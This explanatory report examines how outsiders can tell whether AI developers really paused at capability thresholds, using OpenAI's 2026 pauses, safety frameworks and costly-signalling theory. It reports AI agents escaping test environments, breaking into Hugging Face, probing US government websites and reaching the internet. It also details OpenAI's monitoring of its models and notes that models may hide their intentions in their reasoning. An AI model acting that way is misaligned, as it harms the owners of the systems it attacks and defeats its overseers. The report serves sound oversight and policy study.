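# How outsiders can tell whether an AI developer has paused or slowed at a capability threshold

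## Capability thresholds and the kinds of pause

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each publish a safety framework. This document lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the company's plans for when a model acquires one. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Legislators, rival developers and the public all have reason to care whether the companies keep these promises. But the work happens on private computers, and in most cases only the company can see whether it has stopped. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI announced a series of pauses after some of its AI agents had broken out of their test environments and an upcoming model had come close to a threshold for cyberattack ability. A company can pause many different activities,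 and how an outsider might check a pause depends on which ones it stopped.

### From pretraining to release

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of data. This takes weeks or months on a large cluster of specialised chips. The pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further. OpenAI calls this stage post-training in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary scheme under which AI companies describe their safety practices.

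Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a scoring system grades each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL run therefore involves a great deal of inference (running the model to produce output), because the model has to make each attempt before it can be graded. Many of the tasks also require tools, such as a place to execute code or a network connection, and with these a model can do damage during training, before any customer has used it.

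Developers test a model's abilities both during and after these runs. Staff then start using it for their own work, which at an AI company is largely writing code and running experiments for the next model. This internal deployment often begins well before the public gets access. Release tends to happen in stages. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the model went to a limited set of organisations on the first day, then to paying ChatGPT users and other companies' software over the following days.

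OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from one phase to the next, according to the summary of the post in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company can also stop in the middle of a phase, and both stopping and restarting are technically easy. Its control system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job, and engineers can usually restart a training run from its last saved state.

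The sequence describes one model, but a large developer works on several at once. In August 2026 OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol, training and testing Astra, and planning a larger RL run than any it had under way. "The company has paused" has no clear meaning for such a developer unless the speaker specifies which model and which activity.

### What the companies promise at a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the automation of AI research. Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It reaches Critical when it opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent.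 OpenAI requires most of the safeguards for a High model before release, but for a Critical model it requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

For research automation, High means that the model helps as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024. Critical means either that the model is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or that it causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which puts the 2024 pace at about twenty weeks per generation. OpenAI calls the second definition a lagging indicator. A company that watched three months of such progress before declaring the threshold crossed would by then have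 gone through three generations of models, or well over a year of progress at the 2024 rate.

OpenAI lists only tighter security as a measure for research automation at High, so this threshold does not call for a pause. For cybersecurity at the same level, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release, and against misbehaviour by the model before large-scale use by its own staff. In November 2026 OpenAI released a model that had crossed the research automation threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at High for self-improvement that it was deploying externally. The word "externally" leaves open whether OpenAI had already been using models at that level internally, and for how long.

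At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it largely controls how long the halt lasts. The same instruction applies to cybersecurity, where it was first tested. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical cybersecurity threshold, and it released the model that same month with stronger safeguards. Reaching the top threshold therefore does not necessarily lead to a long, visible halt. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without equivalent ones, but it would have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

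OpenAI itself judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs test scores and other evidence, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board has oversight. Outsiders may well judge the same event differently. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026) that OpenAI had much to explain if this did not count as Critical. The article also included the view that the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Within two weeks, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out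 Critical ability in Astra, a different model from the one that had attacked Hugging Face, and it began to act on that possibility.

Research automation has had less outside scrutiny than the other two categories. The forum essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for naming outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement, in its safety report for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. The essay proposes that independent bodies decide on thresholds instead.

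OpenAI commits to publishing test results and the reasoning behind its decision for "major deployments", with redactions where it sees a need. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties publication to the release of frontier models. These disclosure terms do not require OpenAI to announce that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold, or that it has halted or resumed work. The August statements about Astra went beyond what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model evades human oversight.

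Anthropic and Google DeepMind set different thresholds. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a lower threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one for a model that could dramatically speed up the improvement of AI systems. Anthropic promised to strengthen security at both thresholds and to stop training if it could not meet the security standard in time. At the lower threshold, it also promised a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. It said it would publish key findings from its evaluations. A third version replaced this text in February 2026 and loosened the promise to stop in cases where rivals carry on. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress over historical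 rates, and another for a model that can fully automate any team of Google's AI researchers at comparable cost. It prescribes security measures and a reviewed safety argument, including for large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform government authorities of a serious unmitigated risk, which does not commit it to informing the public.

Developers' safety frameworks change over time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was under revision. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Such a rule would add a routine checkpoint during training. In November, OpenAI was still rating its models High and Critical.

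### Five things a company can pause

A pause is a temporary stop to a named activity. Naming the activity matters because the word "pause" covers at least five different ones, and OpenAI's 2026 announcements include an example of each.

- One training run. The developer holds back a single run, often the largest, and goes on training other models. In August 2026, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put its largest planned RL run on hold and continued with smaller ones.
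- One class of runs. OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". Pretraining falls outside that description, and so, on a literal reading, does RL on models that the company meant only for research.
- Evaluation and tool use. Straight after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped inference in its research clusters for runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet.
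- Internal deployment. Staff lose access to a model, wholly or for some purposes. OpenAI paused those internal activities with Astra that fell short of its new security controls, and let the rest go on.
- Release. The model exists and may be in daily use inside the company, but customers do not get it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in this way, as EconoTimes reported.

A company can stop one of these activities and speed up another. Suppose a developer uses 40,000 of its 100,000 chips for its largest RL run, 40,000 to serve customers and 20,000 to run AI agents that help staff with research. It truthfully announces that it has paused the RL run for a month, and it gives the idle chips to the research agents, which triples their computing power. During that month, the agents find a training method that halves the time the run needs. If the run had three months left, it now needs six weeks,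 so even with the pause it finishes about two weeks ahead of the original schedule.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this in August. It reported great cost and delay to its research, and said it was moving safety work into the new secure environments first. The example shows only that a pause does not prove that a company has slowed.

A company can also slow down without pausing anything. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors. With a fixed stock of chips, that overhead leaves about five sixths of the former capacity for the monitored work. This slows progress, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI would have known about it if the company had not mentioned it.

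### Two errors, and the hardest case

An observer can believe in a slowdown that did not happen, as the invented developer's audience would. A government might then put off a law it would otherwise have passed, or a rival might hold back out of misplaced trust. An observer can also miss a slowdown that did happen. Rivals then keep racing against a competitor that has eased off, and the company gets no credit for what it gave up and has less reason to slow down again. Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. For example, someone who dismisses every company statement will never believe a false one, but will miss any real pause for which the statement is the only evidence.

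Both errors are easy to make because a slowdown is a lower pace than the developer could have kept, and nobody observes that pace directly. If a company's models would let it do research five times as fast as before, and it holds itself to three times, it has slowed down considerably but appears from outside to be accelerating.

Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a developer has paused at the research automation threshold than at the others. The dangers in biology and cybersecurity involve a customer or an escaped model harming people outside the company, so evidence has a fair chance of appearing outside. Hugging Face, for example, had intruders in its systems whether or not OpenAI disclosed it. A model that automates research is used by the company's own staff and need not harm anyone outside. The company can also keep the results, such as a better training method or a stronger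 successor, to itself. Withholding the model from the public doesn't stop this use, and may even free up chips for it that would otherwise have served paying users.

AI companies can hide gains for only so long, since they need revenue and better models bring it in. But the danger OpenAI describes at this threshold is that new capabilities and risks would arrive faster than its oversight can identify and deal with them, and a few months of secrecy would be long enough for that to happen. It is also unclear whether the promised halt would cover using an already trained model for research. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI writes of halting "further development" without specifying. On a narrow reading, the company could stop training the model but keep using it to develop the next one.

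## What makes a sign hard to fake

Outsiders have to infer a slowdown from signs such as an announcement, a late release or a fall in a data centre's electricity use. All of these also occur at companies that have not slowed, so a sign is useful only to the extent that it is more common at companies that have slowed.

### Weighing one sign

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, puts a number on this. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has slowed holds odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. When a sign appears, the observer multiplies:

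odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sign if the company has slowed, divided by its probability if the company has not. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

Suppose a company announces that it is taking more time over its next model, and that such announcements appear in 60 per cent of real slowdowns and 40 per cent of other periods. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds of a real slowdown rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability rises from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent. Suppose instead that an outside inspector finds most of the company's training chips idle, which happens in 50 per cent of slowdowns and 5 per cent of other periods. The ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 2.5 and the probability to about 71 per cent. Idle chips are much stronger evidence than an announcement,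 even though they are slightly less common in real slowdowns, because they are rare at other times.

These percentages are invented, and there have been too few slowdowns to measure real ones. The method is still useful because it lets people who disagree about the company agree on how strong the evidence from the inspector's visit is. Someone who began at 5 per cent would be at about 34 per cent after the visit, and someone who began at 50 per cent would be at 91 per cent.

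Every company that produces the sign without slowing adds to the bottom of the fraction, which lowers the ratio. If 40 per cent of companies that carry on as before would fake a sign, its ratio cannot exceed 2.5, even if every real slowdown produces it. A sign with a ratio of 1 should not change an outsider's estimate of whether a company has slowed. Many people already treat company statements roughly as if their ratio were 1. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, describes an industry that few people really trust, and extends that distrust to the safety advocates who come from inside it.

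### Repeated signs and missing signs

Suppose the chief executive repeats the company's announcement in an interview the next day. Once the press office has settled on a line, the chief executive will repeat it whether or not it is true. Given the announcement, the interview therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the probability stays at 27 per cent. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 a second time would wrongly raise it to 36 per cent. The same applies to ten newspapers that report one blog post. A second sign counts in full only if it would have come out differently had the first one been false, as a power company's meter readings might.

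The absence of a sign also has a likelihood ratio, which the observer calculates by subtracting both percentages from 100. If the inspector finds the chips busy, the ratio is 50 to 95, and the probability of a slowdown falls from 20 per cent to about 12. Absence matters most for a sign that nearly always accompanies a slowdown. If such a sign appears in 95 per cent of slowdowns and 30 per cent of other periods, its absence lowers the probability from 20 per cent to below 2. The absence of a rare sign barely matters. If a leaked memo surfaces in 5 per cent of slowdowns and almost never otherwise, its absence lowers the probability from 20 per cent to about 19.

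A missing sign is evidence only if someone looked for it and the company would normally have let it appear. OpenAI has not promised to announce a halt on an unreleased model, so its silence is weak evidence that it has not halted one.

### What a signal costs, and whom

Companies have reasons to fake these signs, so outsiders need to know why some stay informative anyway. The standard explanation comes from a model of hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In the model, an employer cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. Good workers are worth 2 to the employer and poor ones 1. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs a poor worker 1 in money and effort, and a good worker half as much.

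If the employer asks for 1.5 units of education, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to raise their wage by 1, so they don't get the education. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 for the same raise, so they do. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is then correct, even though education hasn't made anyone more productive. If the employer asks for only 0.8 units, both kinds of worker find it worthwhile, and education no longer distinguishes them.

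A sign is hard to fake when a dishonest company would have to give up much more than an honest one to send it. This difference matters more than how much either gives up. For example, a company that has really stopped its training run loses very little by letting an inspector count idle chips, but a company that has secretly continued would have to give up the run to pass the same inspection.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, brought costly signals into the study of international crises, where leaders try to convince each other that their threats are sincere. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for backing down from. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying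 their hands. Fearon noted that real crises do not always follow this logic, and Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offered one reason. Mobilisation costs money but also makes victory more likely, and in a model that includes both effects, leaders may bluff. A training pause also has mixed effects, because the company loses time but may come out with better security and a better reputation.

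*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more types, based on when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The examples below apply the four types to a developer that wants the public to believe it has paused.

| Type of cost | When the developer pays | Effect of keeping its word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At the start | None | It leaves its largest training cluster idle for a month |
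| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | It publicly promises to start no run above a stated size before a stated date |
| Instalment cost | Later, often in portions | None | It commits part of its computing power to monitoring its models |
| Reducible cost | At the start | It gets some or all of the money back | It leaves a deposit with a third party, which returns it once an auditor confirms the pause |

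Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the same four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They define a costly signal as a statement or action that will bring the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender can't recover whether or not it backs down. Their AI examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), tools that account for the use of chips in data centres (instalment costs) and investment in models whose workings people can interpret (reducible costs). They warn that signals can be noisy, and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

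Each type has a weakness when the sender is an AI company. A sunk cost works as a signal only if outsiders can see it. The "great cost and delays" that OpenAI reported in August 2026 may well have been real, but OpenAI could have reported them even if they weren't. Until someone outside the company measures the delay, the report is no stronger evidence than any other announcement.

Companies can also loosen their own commitments, as Anthropic did with its 2023 promise to pause. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, describes the replacement as a set of goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Laws against false public statements or false figures in securities filings are more binding because a company cannot rewrite them on its own.

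Quek points out that when a signal is paid for in instalments, the sender may stop paying. OpenAI's new monitoring system is a continuing expense, but the company could scale it back without any outsider noticing. The chip-accounting tools on CSET's list would make an unnoticed cutback harder if someone outside the company read the results.

Reducible costs were the most effective type of signal in Quek's experiments. Even a low reducible cost made a sender more credible than a free signal did, while the other three types of cost did so only when they were high. The experiments measured what people believed, though, and a signal can persuade people without being reliable.

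### Claims that evidence could refute

How much evidence can show also depends on how the company words its claim. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed that AI developers make verifiable claims, which they define as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely to be true. Brundage and several of the co-authors worked at OpenAI at the time. They argued that ethics principles are not binding and that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is following its own. They compared this with air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions that keep aircraft safe rather than a manufacturer's publicity about safety.

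OpenAI's August statement contains claims of both sorts. OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" but gave neither the earlier pace nor a way to measure it, so it is hard to imagine a record that would prove this wrong. Its claim of a two-week pause in RL training is more precise. One entry in a log of training jobs could refute it, but only if the reader knew which models and which two weeks OpenAI meant, and the company specified neither.

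Brundage and colleagues recommended several ways to produce the missing evidence, including outside audits, audit trails that record how a company built a system, and precise measurement of a project's computing power. They singled out hardware as the easiest input to govern, because a chip can perform only a known number of operations per second and inspectors can count and trace chips, while anyone can easily copy code or a model. They presented this as an exploratory idea with major practical obstacles. Still, it suggests that physical evidence will usually be harder to fake than anything a company writes. Spence made a related distinction between signals, which a sender can alter, and indices, which it cannot. A chip's maximum speed is close to an index, but the company can change what the chip is working on.

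Without such evidence, Brundage and colleagues expected people to respond with blind trust or blind rejection. Demand for such evidence has since grown inside the industry. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" after the 2026 pauses, and that Anthropic said it also wanted a verifiable mechanism.

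### Five questions to put to a sign

A sign is harder to fake when the developer has less control over it. A developer writes its own blog posts and decides when to release a model, but it has less control over a power company's records and even less over what a former employee says.

The best signs are those a company can produce only by pausing or slowing down. The next best are those it could fake only if many people kept a secret or if it risked legal penalties.

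A sign's usefulness depends partly on how late it arrives. Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July 2026, but it didn't tell the public until around the start of September, after the pause had ended. That delay hardly matters to a historian, but it matters a great deal to a government that has to decide whether to act. If AI progress reached the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold for research automation, a sign that arrived three months late would be three generations out of date.

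A short pause may not show in quarterly figures for computing use. If work that uses a fifth of a developer's computing power stops for two weeks and those chips sit idle, the developer's total for the thirteen-week quarter falls by only about 3 per cent, which ordinary variation could easily hide. The absence of a dip in the quarterly figures is therefore good evidence against a six-month halt but almost none against a two-week one.

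Other possible causes usually weaken a sign the most, because every innocent explanation makes the sign more likely at a company that has not slowed. One such explanation is a shortage of chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary safety pause with staff while the company turned away new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra had strained its capacity. Anyone who saw only the closed sign-up page could have mistaken a shortage for caution. If anything, a company with idle training chips should have had more room for customers, although it may not be able to move chips quickly from research to serving customers.

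A company may also have stopped because a training run failed. It would have to stop to repair the run anyway, so it loses nothing by calling the stop a precaution. Weak demand is another possible reason. A comment in the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* accused OpenAI of using "something like a pause" to excuse disappointing finances. The closed sign-ups a few weeks later suggest that OpenAI did not lack customers, though a company can be short of chips and revenue at the same time. Legal disputes can also delay work. OpenAI put a British data-centre project on hold, citing energy costs and uncertainty over copyright rules, neither of which relates to a capability threshold.

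These explanations tend to leave different traces. A chip shortage should raise prices or waiting times for customers, and weak demand should lower them. An observer who checks for these traces can often rule out some of the alternatives, which makes the original sign stronger evidence of a pause or slowdown.

### When a costly act pays for itself

A pause may be good for business, whereas the theory of costly signals assumes that the signal requires a sacrifice the sender would rather avoid. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as apparently competing to show which is more attuned to safety while both reportedly prepare for trillion-dollar stock market listings. If a reputation for caution raised a trillion-dollar valuation by 0.1%, shareholders would gain $1 billion, which would pay for a considerable delay.

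A company might also profit from rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to its own advantage.

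Spence's model can account for this. He noted that education may bring returns besides a higher wage, such as status, and that these should be counted. The relevant cost of a signal is therefore its cost minus any such benefits. For some AI companies in 2026, that net cost may have been negative.

A company that stops a training run for the sake of its reputation has still stopped it. Its motive helps predict how long the pause will last, since good publicity fades, but is little evidence of whether the pause took place. The reward for looking careful does, however, weaken some signs more than others. Suppose a pause costs $500 million in delay and a reputation for caution is worth $800 million. A company that announces a pause and carries it out gains $300 million, while one that announces a pause and secretly keeps training gains $800 million, minus whatever it expects to lose from being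 found out. The reward therefore makes a bare announcement less believable. If the public gives credit only after an inspector has seen the idle chips, the company cannot collect the $800 million without stopping, so the same reward becomes a reason to pause.

Appearing careful can also hurt a developer's business. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report by The Information that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings. A developer that falls behind may also lose customers to a more capable rival. These risks make it less likely that a developer is only pretending to be careful, but they don't rule it out, since a company can please worried regulators in public while reassuring investors in private.

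The charge of regulatory capture is less relevant to whether a company has slowed. A developer might ask for regulation because it is frightened or because the rules would hold back its competitors, and it could have either motive whether it is working at full speed or has already paused. The request is therefore about equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio close to 1), whatever Amodei's motives.

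## Company announcements: the OpenAI pauses of 2026 and Anthropic's position

The public had little evidence of the 2026 pauses besides company announcements, which are about the easiest sign a company can give. OpenAI stopped or held back parts of its work five times between July and September. Most of its statements were vague about dates, and several came after the work had resumed.

### Five halts and their dates

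The break-in at Hugging Face in July prompted the first two halts. OpenAI stopped some inference in its research clusters and paused RL training on models meant for deployment. It restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then decided job by job what else could resume, so the inference halt has no single end date. The RL pause lasted two weeks and was already over when the public learned of both halts on 18 August. The largest planned RL run was still on hold at that point.

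By then OpenAI had announced restrictions on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported them on 7 August, the day OpenAI judged that the model might have Critical cyber ability. Eleven days later, OpenAI still had a "significant number" of Astra jobs to move to more secure systems.

On 20 September OpenAI stopped work again, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The halt covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause was five or six days old when the public heard of it, although Condon's Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), placed the decision a few hours after a separate disclosure on Friday 25 September. Training resumed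 on 1 October, but OpenAI did not make this public until 23 October, the date given in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The table gives the disclosure lag for each halt, meaning the time between an event inside the company and the public's learning of it.

| What stopped | What could continue | Began | Ended | Public learned | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
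| Frontier inference in research clusters, where runs could execute code or use internet tools | Other inference | July, right after the break-in | Job by job | 18 August | At least 18 days |
| RL training on the latest models intended for deployment | Pretraining, and RL on research-only models | After the break-in, no date given | Two weeks later | 18 August | At least 14 days from the start |
| Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | About 7 August | Job by job | 7 August | None or very short |
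| The largest planned RL run | Smaller runs | No date given | 28 August | 18 August (hold), 1 September (restart) | Unknown for the hold, 4 days for the restart |
| Training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | 20 September | 1 October | 25 or 26 September (start), 23 October (end) | 5 or 6 days for the start, 22 days for the end |

The entries under "What could continue" come from the wording of OpenAI's statements and the news reports. They list work outside each pause's described scope, though OpenAI may have stopped some of that work as well. The lag for the two-week RL pause is a minimum. Condon dates OpenAI's first halt to July, and if the RL pause began then, the public learned of it at least 18 days later.

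One press report gives a different date for the September incident. An early Reuters text, carried in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, says the model accessed the internet on 2 September. The later Reuters version gives only the month. The "2" may be a truncated "20", but if it is correct, OpenAI stopped work 18 days after the incident.

### Believing in a pause that has ended

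OpenAI was much slower to report the end of the September pause than its beginning. Between 25 September and 23 October, a reader who relied on the company's statements would have thought that training of its most capable models was still paused. In fact, training resumed after six days and was running for the other 22. A government that delayed a decision in mid-October because of the pause would have relied on outdated information.

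Condon quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. OpenAI did not say it would announce the restart, and it alone would decide when it was confident, so it could resume without telling outsiders and still keep its promise. The two pauses of known length lasted 14 and 11 days. Based on only these two cases, an outsider who has heard nothing for three weeks after a pause is announced should assume that work has probably resumed.

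The pauses may still have delayed OpenAI's work considerably. A project covered by both the two-week RL pause and the September pause was stopped for 25 of the 92 days from July to September, or just over a quarter. Work that neither pause covered may not have been delayed at all.

OpenAI's descriptions of the pause also changed. In August it wrote that it had paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* said the two-week pause covered "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)". Both phrases may refer to the same jobs, but "certain" could also mean far fewer. News reports then made the scope even less clear. Condon wrote that OpenAI had halted development of its models in July, although the company had kept running smaller jobs and selling its products.

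It is also unclear which training stopped in the September pause. IANS wrote of "training" in general, while KSL reported that RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October. If only RL training had to resume, pretraining may have continued throughout.

The mention of internal inference matters for the harder case of research automation. In August OpenAI mainly restricted training, evaluation and risky research jobs. In September it appears to have also stopped at least some of its own staff from using its best models. Such a halt slows every project that relies on the models, including work on their successors. IANS described the halt as covering only tool-based use, but agents need tools to write and run code for researchers, so even the narrower version would have stopped much of this work.

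### What became of the run on hold

OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, the most conspicuous item in the August announcement, on 28 August, ten days after telling the public that it was on hold. It reported the restart four days later and said new safety and security requirements were by then in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold, a reversal of the arrangement announced in August, when smaller runs continued and the largest was paused.

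It is unclear how long the hold delayed the run. In August OpenAI called the run "planned", but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run that was "previously paused". Either the hold interrupted training that was already under way, or OpenAI used one of these words loosely. If training had not started, the hold may have delayed it by only a few days, or not at all if preparations would have taken until late August anyway.

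OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back were for "future versions of Astra", but did not name a model. If the restarted run was still going 23 days later, the September pause would have stopped it again. An outsider can't tell from these statements when the run finished or which released model came out of it.

### Whether anyone noticed first

No outsider seems to have spotted any of these pauses before OpenAI disclosed them. Axios learned of the restrictions on Astra from the company, and the reports on the other pauses also began with OpenAI's statements.

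Outsiders apparently noticed OpenAI's agents. Condon reports that Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Probing a website leaves entries in its owner's records, but stopping a training run leaves no trace outside the company's data centres, except perhaps in their electricity use. Pauses of two weeks or less were evidently too short or too partial for outsiders to see.

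The fact that nobody noticed a pause is therefore weak evidence that none happened. It also means that no independent observation confirmed OpenAI's August and September statements when it made them.

There are still reasons to believe that OpenAI paused some work. Many employees would have known if the training jobs had kept running, and OpenAI had to admit to embarrassing incidents to explain why it had stopped, which a company inventing a pause for publicity could have avoided. These reasons give much weaker support to OpenAI's broader statement that it had slowed the pace of scaling, because few employees can see how fast the whole company is moving.

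### The new safeguards, and which ones outsiders can check

OpenAI described monitoring in more detail than its other safeguards. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first detection.

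OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. Before the Hugging Face incident, it had focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and the largest RL runs, and had left some tool-using work unmonitored.

In its report on the August announcement, Fortune (2026) noted research from Anthropic and others showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

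An outsider can't confirm any of this monitoring without access to the company's systems. Even the extra computing it uses is hard to detect. If the monitored work takes up a tenth of a company's computing and monitoring adds 20 per cent to that work, the total rises by only about 2 per cent, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in a data centre's power use.

Accounts of what happens after an alert also differ. In August OpenAI wrote that staff were expected to pause the activity. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) described a pause that starts automatically if nobody resolves the alert in time. In November OpenAI's systems automatically stopped a job when the monitors detected that a model had reached the internet, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI may have replaced a human decision with an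 automatic one over those months, or the reports may describe different parts of the system. An inspector could settle this by triggering a test alert and timing the response.

The claim that a company trains its models without live internet access is easier for an outsider to disprove. OpenAI's models now use a stored copy of the web during training, as Kitson (2026) describes in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. A visit from one of the company's training runs in a website's logs would disprove the claim. Such a visit would be hard to recognise, because OpenAI's customers also send agents to websites and the company has to visit websites to collect its stored copy. An absence of suspicious visits would prove little, because most site owners aren't looking for them.

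During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Reuters reported that Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. This public record supports OpenAI's account of the testing, but it doesn't show that training had stopped, because a company can look for security flaws and train models at the same time.

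If OpenAI published a dated safety case for each training run, outsiders could compare its reasons for restarting with what happened afterwards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already rely on them. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework. Training resumed three days later. OpenAI did not promise in its opening statement to publish any safety cases.

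Outsiders can check only part of the review process that OpenAI described in November. They can see whether OpenAI publishes a safety report when it releases a model, but they can't see a review done before staff begin using the model, which is the review that matters most for research automation.

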